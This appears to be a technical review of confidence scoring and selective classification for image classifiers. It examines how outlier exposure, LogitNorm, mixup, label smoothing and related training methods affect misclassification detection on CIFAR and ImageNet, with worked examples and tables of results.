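Failure AUROC is enough for comparing several scores on the same trained classifier, and it is the easiest metric to interpret. Training methods change the classifier, so AUGRC is the better single metric for comparing them, as long as the paper also reports accuracy and failure AUROC. Readers can then see whether a gain came from fewer errors or better ranking. AURC is still needed for comparison with older results, but it is less reliable when a few confident errors could explain the difference.

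A user who already knows the operating point should use the selective risk at the coverage the staff can support, or the highest coverage that keeps the risk below a limit, instead of an area under a curve. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how the two kinds of measure can conflict: a policy that does very well at coverages of 50 to 70% can have the better area and still be the worse choice at 80%. The paper reports such a conflict in an experiment with Monte Carlo dropout. FPR95 describes a single threshold, but that threshold is fixed by the share of correct predictions accepted, and hospitals and factories seldom set their limits that way.

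Some combinations of coverage and accuracy are unreachable with any score, so it helps to rule them out before comparing scores. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of inputs and accepts a share $c$, its accuracy on the accepted inputs cannot exceed $p/c$. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to eight small language models that suggested diagnoses and were right on at most 4.6% of cases of very rare disease. At 10% coverage, even a perfect ordering could not lift their accuracy above 46%, so reaching 50% at that coverage would have required a better model.

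The threshold also has to be chosen on data other than the test set, or the measured risk will be too low. Even on separate data, a threshold that just meets the risk limit may exceed it later by chance. Jürgens and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that computes an upper bound on the true risk at each candidate threshold and, among the thresholds whose bound meets the limit, keeps the one with the highest coverage. They set the permitted chance of exceeding the limit at one in a thousand, chose the threshold on half of their test data and measured coverage on the other half. The guarantee holds only while new inputs resemble the data used to set the threshold.

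## Outlier exposure and its effect on error detection

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier on images from outside its classes and penalises confident predictions on them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced it to help networks recognise inputs from unknown classes. In the main test of OE for misclassification detection, it made errors harder to find. It had seemed promising for this task because a network trained to assign low confidence to outliers might also assign lower confidence to its own mistakes.

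### How the loss works

Each training step uses two batches of images. The first contains labelled images from the known classes, and the network learns from them with the usual cross-entropy loss. The second contains outliers, which need no labels as long as they show none of the known classes. For an outlier, the target is the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The total loss is

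$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the output is from uniform:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k - \ln K.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the outlier term as a cross-entropy, which leaves out the $\ln K$. Because $\ln K$ is constant, omitting it does not change the training.

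Suppose the classifier for adults, children and dogs receives a photograph of a bicycle as an outlier and returns logits of 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the average of their negative logarithms is 1.84. Subtracting $\ln 3$, or 1.10, leaves a divergence of 0.74. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bicycle adds 0.37 to the loss, about twice the 0.17 that a correctly labelled adult with the same logits would add.

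The slope of the divergence with respect to each logit is $p_k - 1/3$, which is 0.51 for adult, −0.22 for child and −0.29 for dog. Training therefore pushes the adult logit down and the other two up. The bicycle would add only 0.04 to the loss at logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, and nothing if all three were equal.

The same weights must also keep the network confident about real adults. The network can meet both requirements only by learning features that separate known images from outliers.

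### Why it was built for unknown classes

Hendrycks and colleagues observed that networks are often very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Nobody can list in advance what a deployed system will encounter, so they trained on a large and varied set of outliers and tested on different ones. For CIFAR they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR.

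In most of the image experiments, a network was first trained normally and then fine-tuned with outliers for 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. The value of $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text, chosen so that accuracy barely changed.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detecting outliers when its training outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Noisy versions of ordinary images didn't work either, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. With varied outliers, outlier exposure (OE) detected unknown classes much better than the plain maximum softmax probability (MSP).

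A method scores higher on OOD tests when it accepts misclassified images from known classes, so it can score perfectly without being any better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

### What happened to error detection

In the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues tested OE on misclassification detection. Their outliers were 300,000 random natural images with all CIFAR classes removed, and they kept the recommended weight of 0.5. They trained ResNet110, a wide residual network (WRN) and DenseNet, each three times with OE and three times without, and always used the MSP as the confidence score. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended study by an overlapping team, reports the same results together with accuracy. In the table, the value without OE comes first, and AURC is multiplied by 1,000.

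| Dataset and network | AURC | Failure AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 9.52 → 10.10 | 90.13 → 90.02 | 43.33 → 46.89 | 94.30 → 93.76 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | 4.76 → 4.83 | 93.14 → 93.09 | 30.15 → 38.78 | 95.91 → 95.53 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.66 → 8.23 | 93.14 → 91.44 | 38.64 → 45.86 | 94.78 → 94.14 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 89.05 → 103.06 | 84.91 → 83.81 | 65.65 → 71.11 | 73.30 → 71.16 |
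| CIFAR-100, WRN | 46.84 → 58.05 | 88.50 → 86.36 | 56.64 → 62.96 | 80.76 → about 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 66.11 → 86.96 | 86.20 → 84.25 | 62.79 → 70.39 | 76.96 → 73.51 |

The value of 79.0 comes from the gap between AURC and E-AURC, which depends only on accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure made every measure worse on every network, by more than the standard deviation between runs. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is mixed. Only DenseNet got clearly worse on both AURC and failure AUROC. For ResNet110, the changes in both were about the size of the standard deviation or smaller. WRN's failure AUROC barely changed, and its AURC rose by 0.07, while the baseline's standard deviation was 0.62.

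FPR95 is the stronger evidence on CIFAR-10. For the WRN, it rose by 8.6 percentage points with OE, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.6. At thresholds that accept 95% of correct predictions, the network without OE would also accept about 123 errors in 10,000 images, and the one with OE about 173.

Zhu and colleagues conclude in the OpenMix paper that OE consistently harms misclassification detection. That holds for the three measures they report there, but their 2024 paper also reports AUPR-Error, which rose with OE on CIFAR-10 for all three networks, from 40.1% to 43.5% for ResNet110. Part of the gain may reflect the higher error rate, which raises the chance level, and for DenseNet the gain was well within the spread. Still, someone who checks only the few least confident predictions might lose nothing from OE on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, AUPR-Error fell slightly.

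### How much of the harm is lost accuracy

OE lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, so part of the rise in AURC comes from extra errors and not from worse ranking. The AUGRC formula can separate the two, since it needs only accuracy and failure AUROC. Applied to the average results on CIFAR-100, it gives (multiplied by 1,000):

| Network | AUGRC without OE | AUGRC with OE | Rise if only accuracy had changed |
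|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 65.2 | 74.8 | 7.4 of 9.6 |
| WRN | 36.4 | 44.7 | 4.8 of 8.3 |
| DenseNet | 51.0 | 65.8 | 10.9 of 14.7 |

Lost accuracy accounts for more than half of the rise in the area measures on every network, and for about three quarters on two of them. The ranking also got worse, by 1 to 2 points of failure AUROC, but the large rise in those measures overstates this decline.

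The training schedule may explain some of the lost accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a trained classifier with outliers. Zhu and colleagues probably used outliers from the start, since they describe one schedule of 200 epochs for all their CIFAR networks and plot the effect of OE over the course of training. A short fine-tuning run might reduce accuracy less, but these experiments do not show whether it would also preserve the ranking.

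### Two explanations for the worse ranking

Zhu and colleagues first attribute the effect to lower confidence. With the WRN on CIFAR-10, OE considerably lowered the average confidence of correct predictions, bringing it closer to that of the errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every score equally would leave their order unchanged. Correct predictions must lose more confidence than wrong ones, or lose it unevenly.

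Their second explanation concerns the network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes for each image just before the logits. Images of one class form a cluster in this space. Let $\pi_{\text{intra}}$ be the average distance between two images of the same class and $\pi_{\text{inter}}$ the average distance between the centres of two classes. Feature space uniformity (FSU) is the ratio

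$$\text{FSU} = \frac{\pi_{\text{intra}}}{\pi_{\text{inter}}}.$$

If images of the same class are on average 4 units apart and class centres are 10 units apart, the FSU is 0.4. A low value means the clusters are tight compared with the gaps between them.

Tight clusters can help with unknown classes, since they leave more empty space between clusters for images from those classes. Misclassified images, however, come from known classes and usually lie much closer to the correctly classified images than foreign ones do. Zhu and colleagues argue that squeezing the clusters erases information about which images were hard, so misclassified images end up among the correctly classified ones. They found a lower FSU with outlier exposure than without it.

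### Two different things to reject

The 2024 paper adds an argument that does not depend on clusters. Chow's rule rejects an input when its most probable class is not probable enough. The best rule for OOD detection instead rejects an input when it is more typical of outliers than of known images, after allowing for how common each is:

$$\text{accept if}\quad \frac{p(x \mid \text{known})}{p(x \mid \text{outlier})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

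where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that come from known classes.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two classes that follow bell curves along a single feature. For example, two equally common classes could have means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, with outliers spread evenly from −10 to 10. If half of all inputs are outliers, the OOD rule accepts any input with a ratio above 1.

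- **An input at 0** could belong to either class, so any prediction is a coin toss. The density of known images there is 0.054 and that of outliers is 0.050. The OOD rule accepts it.
- **An input at 5** almost certainly belongs to the second class if it belongs to either. The density of known images is only 0.002, so the OOD rule rejects it.

Chow's rule would do the opposite in both cases for any reasonable cost of rejection. The two rules can agree when fewer samples lie between the classes, which helps explain why the MSP is a decent baseline for both tasks.

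OE mixes the two criteria in a single score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the OE loss is lowest when the output is

$$p_k(x) = w(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{1-w(x)}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{known})}{p(x \mid \text{known}) + \lambda\,p(x \mid \text{outlier})}.$$

Outlier exposure (OE) gives each input two competing targets, the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution, and cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction is their weighted average. If the weight $w$ is the same for all known images, OE does not change how they rank by confidence, but the ranking can change if $w$ varies between images.

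In a three-class problem, for example, an image that is 90% likely to be an adult but resembles the outliers enough for $w$ to be 0.5 has an MSP of 0.62. A second image that is only 70% likely to be an adult but looks nothing like an outlier keeps its MSP of 0.70, so it gets the higher confidence even though its prediction is more likely to be wrong.

In this ideal case, outliers that never resemble known images would do no harm. Real networks are trained on limited data and generalise from one region to another, so outlier exposure may also affect images that no outlier resembles.

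### Whether compression is the cause

The evidence that lower FSU worsens ranking is correlational. OE lowered FSU, accuracy and the confidence of correct predictions together, and any of these changes could accompany worse ranking without causing it. A better test would change FSU directly while holding accuracy fixed.

The measure is also rather indirect. In the supplement to the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues show that the distance between class centres grew noticeably under OE, so the ratio could have fallen without the clusters shrinking. A ratio is a sensible choice because the scale of the feature space is arbitrary, but an average over all images does not show where the misclassified ones lie. They also argue there that too high an FSU is harmful. Unless someone specifies the best level beforehand, the theory is compatible with a bad result at either a higher or a lower FSU.

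A comparison in the same supplement gives better causal evidence, but about the training target rather than FSU. Zhu and colleagues labelled the training outliers as an extra reject class instead of giving them uniform class probabilities. On CIFAR-100, failure AUROC was 85.5% for ResNet110, 88.1% for the WRN and 86.8% for DenseNet. These values are close to the baseline and 1.7 to 2.5 points above OE, which suggests that the uniform target causes most of OE's harm to the ranking.

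Accuracy fell with the reject class too, by about 2 points on each network. The outlier images therefore seem to reduce accuracy somewhat whatever their label, at least on CIFAR-100.

### LogitNorm as a second case

LogitNorm is another training method for OOD detection, but it uses no outliers. As *RankOOD* (2025) describes it, LogitNorm fixes the norm (vector length) of the logits during training, so the network cannot lower its loss just by scaling them up.

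It did more harm to the ranking than OE. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, these were the changes in failure AUROC on CIFAR-100:

| Network | MSP baseline | OE | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 84.91% | 83.81% | 79.56% |
| WRN | 88.50% | 86.36% | 82.23% |
| DenseNet | 86.20% | 84.25% | 78.14% |

The losses in accuracy were similar to those from OE, between 1.6 and 3.8 points, so they do not explain the difference in ranking. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm raised the FPR95 of the WRN from 30% to 46%, even though it detected unknown classes much better than the baseline.

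One possible reason is that the length of the logit vector carries useful information. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give an MSP of 0.84, while logits of 2, 1 and 0.5, which point in the same direction, give 0.63. With a fixed norm, both give the same training loss, so the network can no longer lower its confidence by shrinking all its logits. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

LogitNorm supports the broader claim that training for OOD detection can make errors harder to find. It doesn't confirm their account of OE, because it uses neither outliers nor a uniform target. They also computed its FSU and report that it fits their theory, but this is only another correlation. The 2024 paper also found that error detection on ImageNet was worse with popular calibration and OOD methods.

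### Independent evidence

The closest thing to an independent confirmation predates the OpenMix paper. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) argued that a classifier should give low confidence both to its own errors and to OOD inputs. To test this, they built two benchmarks, one with 40 classes from CIFAR-100 and one with 200 from ImageNet, and supplied separate outlier images for methods such as OE that train on them. They found that popular OOD methods can harm misclassification detection, and that methods designed for misclassification detection do poorly on OOD inputs. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best overall. This supports the general pattern, but the finding concerns OOD methods as a group.

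More recent work mostly addresses the question indirectly. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, repeats the finding of Zhu and colleagues without retesting it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that OE cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had shifted. The paper attributes the drop to OE training the network to be uncertain on a large set of inputs, which may include unusual views of familiar things. This explanation matches the role of $w$ in the formula for an ideal network, but the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how well confidence ranks errors below correct predictions.

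The largest gap in the research concerns pretrained networks. Many practitioners now start from a network trained on ImageNet or a larger collection, whose features already cover far more than the known classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies OE to plant diseases by fine-tuning an existing classifier at a much lower learning rate. It studies OOD detection, so the effect on misclassification detection remains an open question. Gently fine-tuning a strong network could plausibly avoid much of the accuracy loss seen on CIFAR-100, but the two rejection rules would still conflict wherever images of known classes resemble the outliers.

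## Mixup, label smoothing and other calibration training

Outlier exposure softens the training targets only for images from outside the task, whereas mixup and label smoothing soften them for images of the known classes. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Mixup, label smoothing and focal loss can all bring confidence closer to accuracy, but in the main comparison label smoothing made errors much harder to find and focal loss made them slightly harder to find. The results for mixup depended on the dataset and the measure.

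### How mixup works

Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues presented in 2018, trains a network on blends of two labelled images. For images $x_a$ and $x_b$ with one-hot labels $y_a$ and $y_b$, the blend and its label are

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)y_b.$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is drawn at random from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. At $\alpha = 1$ every weight is equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a common setting, about two thirds of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most blends look almost like one of the two images. The fainter image has an average weight of about 0.10.

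Suppose the classifier for adults, children and dogs trains on a blend of an adult and a dog, with $\lambda = 0.7$. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the first photograph and 100 in the second gets a brightness of 170. The label becomes 0.7 for adult, 0 for child and 0.3 for dog, and the loss is

$$-0.7\ln p_{\text{adult}} - 0.3\ln p_{\text{dog}}.$$

At logits of 4, 2 and 1, the loss on this blend is 1.07. Doubling the logits raises it to 1.82, whereas with a one-hot label for adult the same doubling cut the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. The loss on the blend is lowest, at 0.61, when the network's probabilities match the label, so training doesn't push the network to become ever more confident.

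### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing changes only the labels, moving a little weight from the labelled class to the other classes. With strength $s$ and $K$ classes, the labelled class gets $1 - s + s/K$ and every other class gets $s/K$. At $s = 0.1$, a three-class label of (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033).

Focal loss keeps the one-hot label and multiplies the cross-entropy by a weight that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the labelled class:

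$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\ln p_y.$$

If a classifier assigns the labelled class a probability of 0.844 for one image and 0.5 for another, the second image has about four times the loss of the first under cross-entropy, but about 134 times under focal loss with $\gamma = 3$. Focal loss therefore concentrates training on images whose labelled class has a lower probability.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

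In their paper on confidence calibration, Zhu and colleagues tested whether such methods also help find errors. They trained ResNet110, a WRN, DenseNet and ConvMixer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times per setting, and used the MSP as the confidence score. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for mixup and $\gamma$ to 3 for focal loss, and for label smoothing they moved 0.05 of each label to the other classes.

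Calibration was measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped into intervals of confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the intervals, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, but it also lowered the failure AUROC from 90.76% to 86.93% and raised the AURC from 9.94 to 15.05 (AURC values here and below are multiplied by 1,000). Label smoothing was worse on both failure measures, with an AUROC of 81.89% and an AURC of 24.50.

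The table shows how far the mixup result generalises to the other networks. It lists the value without mixup first. The AUGRC values are calculated from the metric's formula, using accuracy derived from the gap between AURC and E-AURC.

| Dataset and network | Failure AUROC (%) | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.76 → 86.93 | 9.94 → 15.05 | 7.94 → 13.31 | 7.4 → 8.9 |
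| CIFAR-10, WRN | 93.24 → 91.18 | 4.89 → 6.24 | 3.93 → 5.52 | 3.8 → 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.87 → 91.17 | 6.20 → 8.57 | 4.66 → 7.08 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.02 → 90.25 | 8.33 → 9.87 | 6.29 → 8.40 | 6.7 → 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 85.00 → 84.03 | 93.90 → 95.03 | 50.88 → 57.57 | 69.0 → 64.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | 87.75 → 87.47 | 51.97 → 50.54 | 30.18 → 32.00 | 40.0 → 36.3 |
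| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.46 → 86.26 | 67.41 → 64.84 | 35.82 → 37.06 | 53.7 → 49.7 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup clearly worsened the ranking on all four networks. The results on CIFAR-100 were much less negative. For the WRN, the ranking was slightly worse, as measured by E-AURC, but AURC improved because accuracy rose from about 79.9% to 81.4%. The drop in failure AUROC was no larger than the standard deviation between runs. With ConvMixer, both AURC and E-AURC improved.

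Zhu and colleagues conclude that popular calibration methods are useless or harmful for error detection. That is too strong for mixup on CIFAR-100 if the aim is to let through fewer errors overall, because AUGRC improved on all three networks in the table. On ResNet110, AUGRC improved while AURC worsened.

The conclusion holds up better for label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered failure AUROC by 6 to 9 percentage points on the four networks and at least doubled the AURC. On CIFAR-100, AUROC fell by 1 to 2.2 points on ResNet110, the WRN and DenseNet, and accuracy did not rise enough to compensate.

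The team saw similar harm from calibration methods on ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 that was right 70.2% of the time and with a ResNet-50.

### Where mixup puts the errors

Mixup did, however, reduce FPR95 on CIFAR-10, letting through a smaller share of the errors at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. FPR95 fell for all four networks, from 45.0% to 41.2% for ResNet110 and from 42.3% to 37.6% for ConvMixer, though the change for DenseNet was negligible.

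The conflict probably arises because mixup made some errors easier to find but left others among the most confident predictions. AURC, the measure that weights very confident errors most heavily, rose by half for ResNet110, while AUGRC rose by only a fifth. Mixup could therefore help a factory that rejects only its few most doubtful predictions but hurt a hospital that acts on only the most confident tenth.

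In the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues plotted accuracy on the accepted images against the share of images rejected. Mixup was more accurate than ordinary training when few images were rejected, because it makes fewer errors overall, but it became less accurate than ordinary training as more images were rejected.

### Do soft labels erase difficulty?

Zhu and colleagues argue that these methods do harm because they lower confidence on correct predictions. As evidence, they show that mixup and label smoothing reduced the overall ECE but increased it among correct predictions. Accuracy among correct predictions is 100% by definition, so their ECE is 100% minus their average confidence. The increase therefore confirms only that confidence fell, which, as with outlier exposure, does not by itself explain a worse ranking.

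Their other claim, that soft labels erase information about how hard each image is, does concern the ranking. With one-hot labels, more confidence in the correct class always lowers the loss, so the network can keep raising its confidence on a sharp photograph of an adult while its confidence on a blurred one lags behind. Label smoothing gives both images the same target, for example 0.95. Once confidence on the sharp image reaches the target, it stops rising, and confidence on the blurred image can catch up, which shrinks the difference that reflected their difficulty.

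Better calibration alone does not seem to harm misclassification detection. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, focal loss cut the ECE to 1.60%, well below the 2.97% with mixup, and failure AUROC stayed almost the same at 90.70%. On the other CIFAR-10 networks, focal loss lowered failure AUROC by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Zhu and colleagues accept that one method could improve both calibration and misclassification detection, and their flat-minima training did so in most of their tests.

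### The gradient argument against label smoothing

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) explain the harm more precisely in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, label smoothing should not change the order of images by confidence, because it applies the same transformation to every image. It replaces each true class probability $\bar{p}_k$ with $(1-s)\bar{p}_k + s/K$. At $s = 0.1$ with three classes, a top probability of 0.9 becomes 0.843 and one of 0.7 becomes 0.663. The harm must therefore come from images that the network has not fitted well.

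To find it, they compare the gradients of the two losses, which determine how far a training step moves each logit $z_k$. Averaged over the true class probabilities, the gradients for one image are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \bar{p}_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{LS}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - (1-s)\,\bar{p}_k - \frac{s}{K}$$

where CE stands for cross-entropy and LS for label smoothing. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of smoothing alone, $s\bar{p}_k - s/K$. For the largest logit, which belongs to the predicted class, $\bar{p}_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right, so the effect is

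$$s\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{s}{K}.$$

Training moves a logit against its gradient, so a positive gradient pushes the logit down. The term $s/K$ is the same for every logit and cancels in the softmax. The remaining downward push is stronger the more likely the prediction is to be right.

Suppose two images both have logits of 4, 2 and 1, so the network predicts "adult" with an MSP of 0.844 for each. One is an ordinary adult with a true probability of 0.95 for that class. The other is the child in the suit, with a true probability of 0.20 for "adult". At $s = 0.1$, the gradients on the adult logit are:

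| Image | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Effect of smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | −0.106 | −0.044 | +0.062 |
| Child in a suit | +0.644 | +0.631 | −0.013 |

Both losses correctly raise the adult logit for the first image and lower it for the second. But smoothing removes more than half of the upward push on the correct prediction and slightly weakens the downward push on the wrong one. Both changes reduce how far training separates the two images. They are proportional to $s$, so stronger smoothing should do more harm.

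The argument is weaker for real training, where each image has a single label. The extra push on the top logit is then $s(1-1/K)$ if the prediction matches the label and $-s/K$ otherwise. A network trained on CIFAR eventually classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so late in training almost every image gets the same extra push. The imbalance would have to arise earlier and carry over to new images. Xia and colleagues report that an analysis with single labels leads to similar conclusions, and they rely on test data to show that the effect extends to unseen images.

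### Tests of the argument

These tests used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, and a third network trained to label every pixel in photographs of streets. Only the strength of label smoothing changed between runs.

Label smoothing slightly improved accuracy at full coverage, but as coverage fell, the selective risk soon became worse than without smoothing, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. When the error rate among accepted ImageNet predictions was limited to 1%, the smoothed networks could accept almost no predictions. In one street scene, both the smoothed and the ordinary network mistook part of the pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident in that prediction.

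A more direct test compares the largest logits of correct and wrong predictions that have the same MSP. In the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, the largest logit tended to be higher for wrong predictions, as the argument implies. With ordinary training, it was about the same for both groups. The patterns for the vision transformer and the street network were similar but less obvious.

Xia and colleagues also added 50,889 sketches of the ImageNet classes to 40,000 ordinary test photographs. The networks had trained only on photographs, so they should fit the sketches less well. At 10% coverage, the ResNet-50 accepted 9,088 images in each case:

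| Smoothing strength | Sketches accepted | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 94 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 174 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 225 | 549 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 258 | 647 |

Moderate label smoothing of 0.1 nearly tripled the number of accepted errors, from 168 to 470, and most of the increase came from sketches. This fits the claim that smoothing does the most harm on the kinds of input the network has learned least about.

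The effect was weaker on two small tables of customer data, even with a much larger smoothing strength of 0.6. The team suggests that networks fit such simple data more evenly. But few errors remained in those tests, so the curves were also noisy.

Logit normalisation, which changes how a trained network's predictions are scored, brought the networks trained with label smoothing close to the ordinary ones at detecting errors. Soft labels must therefore have left much of the information about which predictions were doubtful in the logits, even though the MSP no longer showed it.

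Label smoothing is a default in many ImageNet training recipes, and Xia and colleagues note that papers sometimes don't mention it. Many public networks that classify well but rank their errors badly were trained with it. Anyone who downloads a public network should check how it was trained before trusting its MSP.

### Whether the argument extends to mixup

Xia and colleagues left mixup out because it also changes the labels and would have interfered with their comparison. They call its effect on selective classification particularly important for future work. Their calculation can still be repeated for mixup's labels.

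Let $r$ be the weight of the fainter image $b$ in a blend, and compare mixup with a loss that uses only the label of the dominant image $a$. The difference between the gradients on logit $k$ is

$$r\left(\bar{p}_k^{\,a} - \bar{p}_k^{\,b}\right).$$

Mixup picks the second image at random, so if the $K$ classes are equally common, $\bar{p}_k^{\,b}$ averages $1/K$. The average difference is then $r(\bar{p}_k^{\,a} - 1/K)$, exactly as in label smoothing with strength $r$.

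On every network in the CIFAR-10 experiments, mixup lowered failure AUROC by less than half as much as label smoothing did. Mixup's average $r$ was about 0.10, while the label smoothing corresponds to a strength of about 0.056, so mixup should have done more harm if only the labels mattered.

The calculation fails for mixup because the second image is visible in the blend. A network can learn to lower its confidence when traces of a dog appear over an adult and keep it high for a clean photograph. Label smoothing provides no such cue because it leaves the image unchanged. The gradient argument may still explain part of mixup's harm, especially when the second image is too faint to recognise. Comparing the largest logits of correct and wrong predictions at the same MSP in a mixup-trained network would test this.

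### RegMixup

RegMixup, which Pinto, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a second loss on blends:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x_a, y_a) + \eta\,L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the second term. The blends are strong, with $\lambda$ usually near one half, so they look clearly different from clean photographs. The network also continues to see every clean photograph with its full label.

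In the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues compared RegMixup with ordinary training on three networks. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first, then RegMixup. The AUGRC values are again calculated from the metric's formula.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.30 → 95.10 | 90.13 → 89.40 | 43.33 → 50.91 | 9.52 → 7.88 | 6.9 → 6.1 |
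| CIFAR-10, WRN | 95.91 → 97.10 | 93.14 → 92.31 | 30.15 → 37.48 | 4.76 → 3.36 | 3.5 → 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.78 → 95.50 | 93.14 → 92.02 | 38.64 → 41.50 | 5.66 → 5.20 | 4.8 → 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 73.30 → 76.15 | 84.91 → 84.80 | 65.65 → 64.75 | 89.05 → 75.76 | 65.2 → 56.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | 80.76 → 82.50 | 88.50 → 88.33 | 56.64 → 56.44 | 46.84 → 40.36 | 36.4 → 32.2 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.96 → 78.68 | 86.20 → 87.14 | 62.79 → 63.98 | 66.11 → 55.81 | 51.0 → 44.3 |

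RegMixup had better accuracy, AURC and AUGRC in all six comparisons, so a user would usually accept fewer errors with it. But failure AUROC improved only for DenseNet on CIFAR-100. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, the higher accuracy explains the whole improvement in AUGRC. RegMixup therefore mainly makes the classifier more accurate, and most of these results do not show that its confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions any better.

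On CIFAR-10, RegMixup lowered AURC but raised FPR95, while standard mixup did the reverse. At a threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, RegMixup would therefore let through a larger share of its errors than ordinary training, although it makes fewer errors overall. For the WRN, about 123 errors in 10,000 images would pass at that threshold under ordinary training, compared with about 109 under RegMixup and 98 under standard mixup. RegMixup's gain in accuracy outweighs its worse FPR95 in this case.

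RegMixup may avoid mixup's surplus of very confident errors because it also trains on clean images with full labels. The comparison cannot confirm this, since the two methods also blend images at different strengths.

### Losses weighted by confidence

In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) compare focal loss, which gives confident predictions less weight, with two losses that give them more. Inverse focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1+p_y)^\gamma$. The AURC-weighted loss uses the weight $-\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the percentile of the prediction's confidence.

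The AURC weight attaches great importance to the order among the most confident predictions, which Zhou and colleagues consider mostly meaningless. They propose a loss that stops the weight from rising above a chosen percentile $t$:

$$\beta(q) = -\frac{\ln\big(1-\min(q,t)\big)}{t}.$$

With $t$ at the median, the weight is 0.58 at the 25th percentile and 1.39 everywhere above the median. The AURC weight keeps rising and reaches 4.6 at the 99th percentile.

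They measured calibration and accuracy. These were the results for ResNet110, averaged over three runs:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.04 | 94.47 | 7.29 | 75.27 |
| Focal | 4.44 | 93.80 | 4.57 | 77.48 |
| Inverse focal | 4.80 | 93.92 | 10.90 | 77.36 |
| AURC-weighted | 2.44 | 93.05 | 5.23 | 74.33 |
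| Capped weight | 1.50 | 92.40 | 3.00 | 74.48 |

Focal loss made calibration worse on CIFAR-10 here, whereas Zhu and colleagues found a large improvement with the same type of network. Differences in the settings included a higher $\gamma$ for images with a low predicted probability for the labelled class, so the calibration benefit depends on the training setup.

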